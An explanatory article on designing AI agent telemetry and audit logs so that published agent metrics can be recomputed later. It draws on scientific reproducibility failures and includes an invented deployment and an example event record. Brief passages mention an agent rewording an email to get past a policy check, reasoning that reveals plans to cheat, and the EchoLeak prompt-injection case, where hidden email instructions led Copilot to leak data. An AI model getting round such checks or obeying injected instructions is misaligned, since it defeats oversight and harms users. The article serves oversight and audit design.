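# Designing agent telemetry that survives later audit and recomputation

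## What auditors need from old agent records

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, for example to run code, query databases, send emails or issue refunds. Companies that deploy agents have begun to publish figures about what those agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for instance, used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. It estimated that 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and that 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

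A customer, a regulator or a court may want to check a figure like that a year or two later. By then the company may have replaced the model and changed its log format, and the engineer who wrote the query may have left. Whether anyone can still recompute the figure depends on which telemetry (the data a running system emits about its own operation) engineers chose to store beforehand.

Anthropic acknowledges that its model, Claude, classified the tool calls and that privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The company also had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session of agent work, so it could count only single tool calls, not whole tasks. An outsider could not recompute the 0.8% figure from the published page, although these limitations don't make it wrong.

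### An invented deployment

Suppose a company's agents made 500,000 runs in March 2026. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction until it stops. In 8,000 of those runs, the agent took exactly one irreversible action, with human approval in 6,000 runs and without it in 2,000. The company reported that "0.40% of runs took an irreversible action without approval." An auditor must recompute that figure in September 2027.

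An auditor can easily recompute the rate (2,000 / 500,000 = 0.40%), but the two counts are difficult to verify. The 2,000 depends on what "irreversible" and "approval" meant in March 2026. The 500,000 includes 492,000 runs in which nothing irreversible happened, and the auditor needs evidence of those as well, because without it the company can't show how many runs there were.

Rounding can hide small discrepancies. Any count from 1,975 to 2,024 rounds to 0.40%, so an auditor who finds 1,980 unapproved actions has matched the published percentage but still has 20 runs to explain. It is better to ask for the counts. The same counts can also be reported in ways that sound quite different, such as "1.6% of runs took an irreversible action" and "a quarter of the irreversible actions had no approval."

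Each later section changes one thing about this deployment, such as a lost batch of records or a new definition of approval, and shows how that affects the 0.40% figure.

### What a run leaves behind

The harness is the program around the model that builds its prompts, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Many papers call this program a "scaffold" and use "harness" for the larger system that runs and grades a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. The March figure also measures the two together. With the same model, a harness that asks a person before every refund will produce a different rate from one that does not.

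During a run, the harness and the systems around it write event records, each a stored description of one event, such as a tool call or an approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example from an agent that emails documents for a firm. The record holds the agent's version, the user it acted for, the tool's name, the recipient, a reference to the permission the agent relied on, the time, and a hash of the attachment. A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. An auditor who later obtains the attachment can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same file.

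The schema is the agreed list of fields in an agent record, with their names, types and meanings. Of these three, people tend to forget the meanings.

A transcript, also called a "trace" or "trajectory", is the ordered text of the whole run (instructions, model output, tool calls and tool results). Event records are shorter and easier to count than transcripts, so an auditor will usually compute results from event records and open transcripts to check the records. Even a full transcript can omit part of the model's input. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the instructions in a test come from the test, the scaffold and the model's provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

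A metric is a number computed from many records by a stated rule. The 0.40% figure is a metric, although the company has so far stated very little of the rule behind it.

### Dashboards and audit records

Most companies that run agents already collect plenty of telemetry, but they collect it for operators, who keep the service working and want to know whether something is going wrong now. Operators can sensibly discard most of the data. *Sampling*, a guide from the widely used open-source telemetry project OpenTelemetry, explains that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less often represents the rest very accurately. A 1% sample of the March runs would keep about 5,000 runs and about 20 of the 2,000 unapproved actions. That would be enough for an operator to spot a sudden jump and for an auditor to make a rough estimate, but the auditor could not recover the exact count or investigate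 the other 1,980 cases. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling when regulation prohibits a company from dropping data and the company has no low-cost way to store the unsampled data.

Operators' systems also overwrite old values. When a run's status changes from "waiting for approval" to "done", the earlier status is lost because nobody on shift needs it. An auditor needs it to check that approval came before the action, since later approval doesn't count. The systems summarise records too, for example into tables of daily totals, which are fine for watching a trend but can't be recalculated under a new definition.

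An audit record may leave out some runs, as long as the omission is documented. Suppose the company kept one run in a hundred, chose them by a fixed rule on the run's identifier, and recorded the rule and the date it took effect. The auditor could then estimate the total number of runs, with an error range. Without that note, the same files would lead the auditor to think that the company made only 5,000 runs in March. Engineers who build for audit usually aim for complete records, though. The documentation of ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for cloud services, says that, unlike ordinary application logs, audit logs usually have long retention periods and providers must guarantee that they are complete. It recommends write-once, read-many storage.

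Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that monitoring is not enough for an audit, because a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name and still omit approvals or the caller's identity, or lack protection against later edits. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant records, nobody can decide from the log whether an agent complied, however many events the log contains.

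The March example shows how much one missing field can matter. If the harness logged all 8,000 irreversible actions but no approvals, the share of runs with an unapproved irreversible action could be anywhere from 0% to 1.6%. Logging more actions without approvals would not narrow that range.

The gap widens when an agent works across several companies' systems. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal to the internet standards body IETF, Kühlewind (2026) observes that system logs, tracing tools and authorization systems each record part of what happened but offer no common way to connect a user's intent, the permissions in force and the resulting action.

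### Three grades of recomputation

"Recompute the figure" can mean three different jobs, which ask for different things from the archive.

| Grade | What the auditor does | What the company must have kept | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat calculation | Computes the metric from the same records with the same definition and code | The records as they stood, the definition, the code and its software environment | Does the published number follow from the records? |
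| Revised calculation | Computes the metric from the same records with a changed definition, classifier or code | Records detailed enough for a rule that nobody had in mind in March 2026 | How far does the number depend on the rule? |
| Re-execution | Runs the agent again | The model, harness, prompts, tools and task data | What does the agent do when someone runs it now? |

Scientists divide the work in nearly the same way. The Center for Open Science, in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), distinguishes reproducibility (same data, same analysis), robustness (same data, other reasonable analyses) and replicability (new data). *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes a US National Academies definition that separates reproducibility, which involves the original data and code, from replicability, which involves collecting new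 data.

The Center for Open Science reports that, in a large review of social and behavioural research, 54% of the papers that went through a reproduction test reproduced precisely, 34% of independent reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow tolerance, and 49% of replication attempts succeeded. Measures of these different kinds of repeatability were only weakly related. Passing one kind of test is therefore only weak evidence that an agent metric would pass the others.

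Of the three, **repeat calculation** is the one an auditor should insist on first. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, counted a paper as approximately reproducible if the new effect came within 15% of the original. A count of log entries should match exactly. If the original count was 2,000 and the repeat returns 1,987, either the code or the records have changed, perhaps unintentionally. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* warns that the "same code" can give different results in a different software environment, and that the "same data source" may hold different data if people keep updating it. An auditor checking a 2026 count in 2027 should therefore ask for a frozen copy of the 2026 records rather than rely on access to the company's live database.

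If the company used a model to decide which actions were irreversible and stored each answer, the auditor only has to count the answers. Otherwise, the auditor must run the classifier again and may get different answers, because Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model-based graders. If the provider has since withdrawn the classifier, the auditor must use another method, which makes the result a revised calculation rather than a repeat of the original.

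Recalculating a score from old logs can change it substantially. Kirgis and colleagues re-examined the logs of 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent plays an airline's customer service representative. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including policies that contradicted the official answer and ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer. Without those tasks, the average estimate of how reliably an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

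The invented company could face something similar. Suppose that by 2027 a blanket approval, given once in the morning for everything the agent might do that day, no longer counts. An auditor can apply the new rule to the March records only if they contain the time and scope of each approval, not just a yes or no. If the rate then rises, the company did not necessarily miscount in March, because it was using a different rule.

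**Re-execution** is the check least suited to this job. The auditor cannot repeat 8,000 irreversible actions, so they need simulated tools that return what the real tools returned in March. The provider may also serve a different model under the same name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a testing system that for this reason records both the model identifier the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. It also stores the complete context before each model call and every change to the files in the agent's workspace. Even with all these records, re-execution produces new runs, and agents vary from run to run, so a rate of 0.35% in 2027 would neither confirm nor refute 0.40% for March 2026.

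### The auditor's five questions

Nian and colleagues set out what an auditor must establish about a single action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A rate over 500,000 runs needs a somewhat different list, because the auditor is also checking a population and a rule of counting. In the order in which it makes sense to ask:

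1. Are the records all there?
2. Are they unaltered?
3. Do the fields mean what they meant?
4. Which rule produced the number?
5. Were the records true when written?

An unaltered log can still be incomplete, though people often confuse the two properties. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm hands over a signed log where each entry contains a hash of the one before, so an edit in the middle would break the chain. The log passes every check, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. Perhaps the agent sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account. Cryptography protects only the entries that somebody wrote and handed over. The financial auditing standard ISA 315 already separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record).

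Records can be protected against alteration to different degrees. Nian and colleagues use a four-step scale: no protection, logs that only allow additions, logs chained by hashes, and signed records that a third party can verify without relying on the original system.

Hashes can't show whether a field's meaning has changed. Suppose that in March 2026 the field "approved" was true only when a person had clicked a button, and that in June engineers let an automatic policy check set it as well. The March values would still match their hashes, but an auditor who read the 2027 documentation would mistake some of the 6,000 human approvals for automatic ones, or at least be unable to rule out that they were automatic.

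Zhao calls a claim auditable when someone has specified four things before looking at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule. The company's published sentence falls short of this standard because it names no month, leaves "irreversible" and "approval" undefined, and identifies no records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao observes that it does not specify which records settle a given claim.

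Zhao's verdicts of "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable" apply to claims that cover every action, which a single proven exception contradicts. A single error affects a rate much less, since one misjudged run shifts the 0.40% by only 0.0002 percentage points. An auditor checking a rate will therefore more often report a new number with a range than one of these verdicts. "Undecidable" is still the right verdict when the range is too wide to be useful.

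The truth of the records is the hardest of the five to establish, because auditors cannot confirm it from the log they are examining. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Zhao gives an example closer to the March figure, in which a chat interface logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the firm's authorization server, the separate system that issues permissions, held no permission for it.

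If some of the invented company's 6,000 approvals were of that sort, recalculating would still give exactly 2,000 unapproved actions, but the published rate would be too low. To detect this, the auditor needs a second record written by a component the agent does not control. Even that record shows only that someone approved, not what the person understood at the time.

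## Why published scientific results could not be recomputed

Scientists have tried for years to recompute one another's published numbers, and they fail often enough that other scientists have counted the failures. Most of the causes are mundane, such as an author changing email address, a software library dropping a function, or an analyst leaving out rows without telling anyone. A company that publishes a figure about its agents can run into all of these problems. Most are easy to prevent in the month the company computes the figure but very hard to repair eighteen months later.

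### Data that no longer exist

For *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (2014), Vines and colleagues requested the data behind 516 ecology articles that were 2 to 22 years old. Among articles whose authors reported the status of their data, the odds that a data set still existed fell by 17% with each year of article age. For articles from the early 1990s, as little as 20% of the data was available. The main obstacles were dead email addresses and obsolete storage devices.

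Odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of loss, so a 17% fall in the odds lowers the chance of survival by less than 17%. A data set with a 90% chance of surviving has odds of 9 to 1. At this rate, the chance is still 87% after eighteen months, 58% after ten years, and about 18% after twenty. Deletion is therefore a greater danger than slow decay to a September 2027 audit of the March 2026 figure. Companies tend to delete logs on a schedule, which removes all the March records at about the same time.

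SCORE, the large review of social and behavioural research mentioned earlier, sampled papers from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers whose data the reviewers looked for. Where the original authors had shared both data and code, 77% of the tested papers reproduced precisely. Where the reviewers had to rebuild the data set from public sources, for example by fetching census tables and repeating the processing steps described in the paper, only 11% did. Careful authors may be more likely to share, so sharing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. An auditor who asks for the March event records and gets none is in a worse position than the reviewers who rebuilt data sets, because no public source contains the company's tool calls.

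### Old code on new computers

Suppose the data do survive. The next step is to run the code, and here the results are bad.

In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021) downloaded 2,109 replication packages from the Harvard Dataverse, a public repository. Each package bundles the data and code behind a published result, and together they held 9,078 files written in the statistical programming language R. The researchers tried the files under three versions of R, released in 2015, 2019 and 2020, and counted a file as successful if it ran to the end under any of them. They allowed an hour per file and five hours per package.

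Of the files that either finished or crashed, 25% finished. The researchers then used a program to repair the most common faults, such as a file path that exists only on the author's computer or a library that the code uses but never installs. That raised the success rate to 40%. The program could not determine the order in which the authors intended the files to run, so it may have started some analyses at the last step. A person would presumably have gotten more of them to run.

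The percentages also depend heavily on the denominator. About half of the files hit the time limit, and the researchers excluded them. With the time-outs counted as failures, the repaired code succeeded only 20% of the time. The paper's abstract also disagrees with its results table. The abstract says 56% of files crashed after repair, but the table implies 60% and gives 56% as the success rate when the best outcomes of both attempts are combined. Readers can notice this only because the table includes the counts. The March figure has the same weakness, because if the harness stopped some runs at a time limit, someone had to decide whether to include them in the 500,000.

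Python users' results were no more reproducible. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen collected notebooks, files that combine code, explanation and output, from repositories linked in biomedical papers. They then built a software environment for each notebook from its listed requirements and ran the notebook automatically.

| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
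|---|---|
| Downloaded | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Came with a standard list of required software | 15,817 |
| All the listed software installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Of the notebooks the researchers tried to run, 5.6% reproduced their results. Among those that ran without errors, 73% did. Most failures occurred because the code would not run. Missing or unusable software modules alone stopped 6,588 notebooks. Another 1,249 could not load a file because the author had never deposited it or the path pointed to a folder on the author's machine. The 324 notebooks that ran without errors but gave different results are more worrying for an auditor, since no error message shows that something has changed.

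Samuel and Mietchen ran their study in 2021 and again in 2023. By the second run, their own code had compatibility errors, dependency conflicts and calls to outdated functions, and they had to repair it before it would run. The second run took 43 days instead of five. It covered nearly three times as many notebooks, and a power failure and storage faults slowed it down. If reproducibility researchers had this much trouble with their own two-year-old code, a company should not expect a forgotten query from March 2026 to work without repair.

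*The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) found that only 14 of 100 packages from a leading software engineering conference were reproducible, though 40 ran completely and another 24 ran in part. One major barrier was that the packages gave no guidance on how to validate the output, so a person who reran one couldn't tell whether the numbers were right. A company can easily avoid this by storing the original counts next to the code that produced them.

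Code that runs without errors can still produce slightly different results. Trisovic and colleagues compared the new output with the old for three of the 127 packages in which every file had succeeded. In one of them some decimal digits had changed, possibly because a library the code relied on was no longer available for that version of R. They also searched all the packages for R libraries that record provenance (what a piece of data was made from, by what process and by whom) and found none in use.

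### Journals that check before they publish

Some journals do much better. Among the journals Trisovic and colleagues compared, those with the strictest data policies had the highest rates of working code. The Center for Open Science also found higher reproducibility in journals that required data sharing.

In *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the analyses of 110 recent articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. They got the reported result for over 85% of the published claims. Trisovic and colleagues cite an earlier attempt by the economists Chang and Li on 67 papers from 13 well-regarded economics journals, which reproduced 33% of the results without the authors' help and 43% with it. The rise from 43% to 85% is large, but it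 can't all be credited to journal policy because the two projects differ in sample and method.

Some journals also test the package themselves. Lars Vilhuber, Data Editor of the American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several of the main economics journals, runs a laboratory that tries to reproduce about 400 articles a year before they appear. By its own count, the laboratory has examined roughly 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports telling authors what to fix. Most papers need no more than two rounds.

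Undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do almost all of this work. The check is useful partly because they have never seen the project. If they can't get the published number out of the package, the authors have to repair the package while they still remember how it works.

A company could do the same for very little money. In April 2026, before it sends out the 0.40%, it gives the archive and the written instructions to someone outside the team that computed the figure, and that person tries to reproduce the 2,000 and 500,000. Anything that person has to ask about is missing from the archive, and the analyst is still there to answer.

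Sharing a working software environment along with the code also helps. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) compared three ways of presenting methods from computational social science. Testers hit 65 errors in the first condition, 46 of which came from the repositories themselves (missing files, broken dependencies, ambiguous instructions). With a ready-made cloud environment, they hit eight. The share of successful attempts rose from 72.2% to 90%, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The cloud environment also caused a new failure, because one method needed more memory than the service provided.

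The labour involved used to be a good reason not to check published results. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a reproduction of 110 social science papers that involved 347 researchers, and proposes a system of several AI agents to do such assessments automatically. Such agents will probably make rerunning an analysis take little human labour. They can rewrite a broken file path in seconds, but they can't recover a deleted table or determine which rows an analyst removed by hand.

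### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

The large studies count failures without saying much about how a wrong number comes about. For that, single cases are better.

In November 2006, researchers at Duke University published the first of several papers on predicting which cancer patients would respond to which chemotherapy. They worked with cell lines (cancer cells grown in the laboratory) and microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. They used cell lines that were sensitive or resistant to a drug to derive a "genomic signature", a pattern of gene activity that was supposed to predict a patient's response. Duke later began clinical trials based on this work, as Coombes recounts in *Cell Lines, Chemotherapy Response, and the Need for Reproducible Research*.

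Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two statisticians at a cancer centre in Texas, tried to reproduce the analysis from public data. Their slides, *Genomic Signatures*, show that they first followed the published description. They condensed the activity of the selected genes into a few scores, then fitted a model to the training data that used the scores to separate sensitive from resistant samples. When they applied the model to the test data, the samples didn't separate in the same way, as they should have, and Baggerly and Coombes asked in the slides, "Did we do something wrong?"

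The papers did not describe well enough which cell lines the Duke group had used, which genes it had selected, how it had built the models, or exactly what it had predicted. The two statisticians therefore inferred these details by looking for the procedure that would turn the raw data into the reported results. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, call this "forensic bioinformatics".

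Baggerly and Coombes work through five case studies in their paper and remark that the most common errors are simple. Some of the published gene lists were off by one row, so each entry named the neighbour of the gene the analysis had picked out. This can happen when one program expects a header line and another does not. In some of the data, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed, and a signature built on those data would recommend a drug to the patients least likely to benefit from it. At the time, doctors were assigning patients in clinical trials to treatments based on the published results. Duke eventually stopped the trials, and journals retracted several of the papers.

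The same two slips would affect the March figure differently. If an analyst pastes the column of 8,000 approval flags one row too low beside the 8,000 irreversible actions, about 2,000 flags still read "no" and the company still reports 0.40%. But many of the flags now belong to the wrong actions, so any breakdown by tool or customer is unreliable. Swapped labels are easier to catch. If the analyst reads 1 as "unapproved" when it meant "approved", the rate becomes 6,000 / 500,000, or 1.20%, and somebody will probably ask why it has tripled.

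### Growth above 90% debt

In the second case, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that advanced economies whose public debt exceeded 90% of GDP had grown by an average of −0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians in several countries cited the work to argue for cutting public spending.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce the result and repeatedly failed. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), his teachers at first assumed the mistake was his. Convincing them otherwise took about a month. Herndon then asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it in April 2013.

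With the spreadsheet open, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could separate three problems:

1. The formula for the average stopped five rows too early and so left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
2. Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some years for which data existed, including the late 1940s in New Zealand, when debt was high and the economy grew well.
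3. They had averaged within each country first and then given every country the same weight. The one remaining year for New Zealand, in which the economy shrank by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as 19 British years with average growth of 2.4%.

Corrected for all three, average growth above the 90% line was 2.2%.

The spreadsheet formula accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points, although it is the error most people remember and the World Economic Forum's guide attributes the −0.1% to it alone. Most of the difference came from the exclusions and the weighting, neither of which was a clerical error. Equal weights can be defended because they stop one country's long episode from dominating the average, but a reader of the original paper couldn't judge that choice without knowing how few years of data some countries contributed. Companies that average a rate customer by customer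 run the same risk, because a customer with ten runs and one unapproved action has a rate of 10% and counts as much as a customer with 100,000 runs.

Exclusions are probably the most likely of the three to cause problems in an agent audit, because there are many good reasons to exclude a run. Suppose the invented company's engineers also made 20,000 test runs on dummy accounts in March 2026, and the agent took an unapproved irreversible action in 600 of them. The archive holds all 520,000 runs. The analyst reasonably filtered out the test runs, but did it by hand and kept no record of it.

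| | Runs | Unapproved irreversible actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, April 2026 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 0.40% |
| Auditor, September 2027 | 520,000 | 2,600 | 0.50% |

The company and the auditor have both divided correctly. But if the records don't mark which runs were tests, neither can prove whether the 20,000 excluded runs were tests or just inconvenient.

### From cause to record

Six causes explain nearly all the failures described above. One remedy is a manifest, a stored list of the exact versions of everything that produced a run or a metric.

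| Cause | How it showed up in science | Record that would have prevented it in an agent deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Obsolete storage devices, authors nobody could reach | A frozen copy of the month's event records that belongs to the company and not to one employee |
| Missing dependencies | Notebooks that stopped at an absent module | A manifest for the metric, with a stored copy of the software environment |
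| Undocumented manual steps | Scripts with no stated order, columns out of line by a row | One script that leads from the event records to the published figure with no copying by hand |
| Ambiguous labels | "Sensitive" and "resistant" reversed | A schema that spells out what each value means, and an identifier that ties each approval to its action |
| Unrecorded exclusions | Missing years for New Zealand | A list of the excluded runs, with the reason, the date and the name of whoever decided |
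| Unavailable code | A month of failed attempts before the spreadsheet arrived | The query exactly as the analyst ran it, with its weights and the counts it returned |

Missing dependencies stopped more notebooks than any other cause, but they are a smaller threat to a metric like the March figure, which is one count divided by another. A competent auditor could rewrite that query in an afternoon. Dependencies matter more if a model classified the actions, since the classifier is then a dependency too. Lost records and unrecorded exclusions are worse, because even a skilled auditor can't recover them. A company with time to address only two of the six causes should freeze the records and document what it excluded.

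### Where the comparison with science fails

A laboratory that loses its data can often repeat the experiment. SCORE's researchers attempted this for 164 papers, and the average effect in the new data was less than half the original size (a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science). Even with smaller effects, the new data answered the original researchers' questions.

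The company has no such fallback, because it cannot recreate the combination of customers, account states and staff on duty to approve refunds that existed in March 2026. Running the agent again would only produce new runs.

Auditing agent telemetry is more like studying economic history than laboratory biology, because the events happened once and the auditor has only records to work from. Herndon was in the same position with the years from 1946 to 2009, but growth and debt are public statistics, so he could see that something was wrong before he had the spreadsheet. An auditor of agent telemetry usually has only one source, which belongs to the company that published the figure. Outside records, such as those of a bank that processed the refunds, cover only some of the actions and none of the 492,000 runs in which nothing irreversible happened.

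The other limit, which applies to both science and agents, is that a reproducible number can still be wrong. Anyone who recalculated the Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet would have got −0.1% every time. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, an earlier report on the 110 articles that Brodeur and colleagues examined, found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, even after setting aside minor problems like missing packages and broken paths. Over 85% of the results were reproducible, so some of the faulty code must have reproduced its results. Herndon and his teachers found the errors because they read the formula and asked whether it was a sensible way to average.

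An auditor of the March figure has to do the same, because a rule that counted emails and refunds as irreversible but omitted deleted files would return the same 2,000 on every recalculation.

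## What to record, and which component should record it

An auditor who wants to argue that deleted files should count as irreversible actions needs March records that show which files the agents deleted, so engineers have to decide what to record before March begins. It is safer to start from the figure the company plans to publish and log the events used to calculate it than to log whatever the harness makes easy to log.

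### From the metric to the fields

The first step is to write the metric as a formula. The next is to list every quantity in the numerator and denominator, including conditions left implicit in ordinary wording. The last is to name, for each quantity, the event that establishes it and the component closest to that event.

The March figure is U / N, where

- N is the number of runs that started from 1 to 31 March 2026, leaving out tests;
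- U is the number of those runs in which at least one irreversible action took effect without a person having approved it beforehand.

The company's published sentence has nine words. Spelled out, it contains eight conditions:

| Condition | Event that establishes it | Component that should record it |
|---|---|---|
| The run belongs to March | Run started, with the time | Harness |
| The run was not a test | Run started, with the type of account | Harness, from the account database |
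| The action took effect | Action executed | The system that executed it, such as the payment system |
| The action was irreversible | Reversibility decided under a named rule | The program or model that applied the rule |
| Somebody approved it | Approval given or refused | Approval service |
| That somebody was a person | The same event, with the signed-in account | Approval service |
| The approval came first and covered this action | Both events, with their times and the approval's scope | Approval service and executing system |
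| The action belongs to this run | One identifier in all the records | Harness, which issues the identifier |

Approval is awkward to measure because the company counts the actions for which nobody can find an approval, of which there are 2,000. Zhao points out that a missing permission proves a violation only if the log that should hold it is complete for the period. If the approval service lost one average day of records, about 194 approved actions would look unapproved, and the measured rate would rise to 0.44%.

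Nian and colleagues note that if a log shows no approval step, either the step never happened or nobody recorded it, and that telling the two apart may take explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The harness can prevent much of this confusion by recording when it did not request approval as well as when it did. If it logged "approval requested" and the approval service has no answer on file, an auditor can see that something is missing. A configuration file that requires approval for refunds can't replace these records, since it shows only what the harness should have done.

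Whether an action is reversible is a judgement, so the company should store what the judgement depended on as well as the answer. For example, deleting a file is irreversible if no backup exists, but a log entry that says only "delete" doesn't show whether there was one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping details of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, from before, during and after the agent's use of it.

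*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) formally defines what such a log must achieve. A rule first selects the actions a system must account for. For each selected action, the log must tie together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's position in the session, so that nobody can later deny any of them or alter them unnoticed. For the March figure, the rule should select every tool call. If it selected only "irreversible actions", the harness would apply the March definition at the moment of logging, and an auditor whose broader definition included deleted files would find none to count.

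The eight conditions give the minimum needed to repeat a calculation. To prepare for a revised calculation, the engineers should go through the exercise again with two or three definitions that a critic might prefer. For example, a critic who doubts that people read what they approve needs to know when the request appeared on the approver's screen.

### The record of a run, in order

Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. They intended this division for benchmark tests, but it also works for a deployed agent.

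The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the task, the tools and stopping conditions that the harness sets, and any system prompt (standing instructions that come with every task). The company should keep the text exactly as the model received it. It can't rebuild that text from the prompt template and the customer's message alone if the harness also inserted a search result or cut an old message. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a format that applies the same principle to retrieved documents, listing the passages that entered the model's context instead of those the agent could have looked up.

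EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attacker to extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues observe that public advisories describe what happened but omit the information that would explain why the agent complied. To explain that, investigators would need the email as the agent took it in, the intermediate prompts and the outputs.

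Execution is the loop of model output, tool calls and results. The company should keep the model's output and, where the provider supplies it, the model's written reasoning. This reasoning can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. The 0.40% figure doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

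The log entry for each tool call needs the call's arguments and result. Nian and colleagues describe a log that notes a database query but omits its arguments and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action. They therefore propose measuring both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of required fields that are preserved for each. A log without arguments could score 100% on the first measure and still leave an auditor unable to tell a €5 refund from a €5,000 one.

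Errors and retries are easily lost from the record, because a harness that retries automatically may log only the final success. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log keeps only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent got around the policy. Retries can also change counts. If a refund request times out and the harness sends it again, the payment system may issue the refund twice. The March metric would stay the same because it counts runs, but a metric that counted actions would rise by one.

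For an approval, the company should record the approver's account, the time and the scope. Zhao's example policy ties each approval to a recipient and the exact attachment, but lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. For a delegation, the company should record which agent assigned the work and which agent did it. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a suspicious call can identify only the last agent in the chain.

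The outputs are the final answer, the reason the run stopped and any grading. A run can stop because the agent marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A company that leaves out runs that hit a limit changes N. Kirgis and colleagues also want the grader's input, rubric and decision logged, since grading is itself a source of variation. A deployed agent often has no grader, but the classifier that labels actions as irreversible does a similar job. The log should include that classifier's input, the rule it applied and its answer.

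Ezell and colleagues add information that the sequence of messages may not show: how the agent gained access to a tool (with the user's credentials, the developer's or an account it created), what instructions it received for using the tool, and what the tool already stored about the user. They recommend that companies keep complete inputs and outputs by default for the model and the other components, and put redacted versions in incident reports. Their readers investigate single incidents and need a lot of detail about one run. An auditor checking a rate can usually manage with less detail per run, but needs it for all 500,000 runs.

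### One complete record

The record below describes one of the 2,000 unapproved actions, a refund of €84.50. The harness wrote it after the payment system had answered.

```json
{
  "record_id": "ev-48213907",
  "schema": "agent-events/3",
  "written_by": "harness/5.8",
  "run_id": "run-184422",
  "parent_run_id": null,
  "run_type": "customer",
  "sequence": 14,
  "manifest_id": "man-0311",
  "acting_for": "user-58210",
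  "event": "tool_call",
  "action_id": "act-90b7",
  "attempt": 1,
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order": "A-20918", "amount": "84.50", "currency": "EUR"},
  "requested_at": "2026-03-11T09:14:07.120Z",
  "answered_at": "2026-03-11T09:14:08.455Z",
  "result": {"status": "refunded", "refund_id": "pay-661204"},
  "error": null,
  "reversibility": {"label": "irreversible", "rule": "irreversible-actions/4"},
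  "approval": {"status": "not_requested", "rule": "refunds-under-100/2", "approval_id": null}
}
```

| Field | Meaning and use |
|---|---|
| record_id | Identifies this entry, so that an auditor can spot duplicates |
| schema | The version of the field definitions in force |
| written_by | The component that wrote the entry, with its version |
| run_id | The run to which the action belongs, needed because the metric counts runs |
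| parent_run_id | The run that delegated this one; empty here because a customer started it |
| run_type | "customer" or "test", which decides whether the run counts towards N |
| sequence | The position of the event in the run |
| manifest_id | Points to the exact versions of the model, prompts and tools |
| acting_for | A pseudonym for the user whose task this was |
| event | The kind of event |
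| action_id | The identifier that the harness also sent to the payment system |
| attempt | 1 for a first try, higher for a retry of the same action |
| tool | The tool the agent called |
| arguments | What the agent asked the tool to do |
| requested_at, answered_at | When the harness sent the request and when it received the answer |
| result | The payment system's answer, with its own reference for the refund |
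| error | The error code, if the call failed |
| reversibility | The label and the version of the rule behind it |
| approval | Whether the harness asked for approval, under which rule, and where the answer is |

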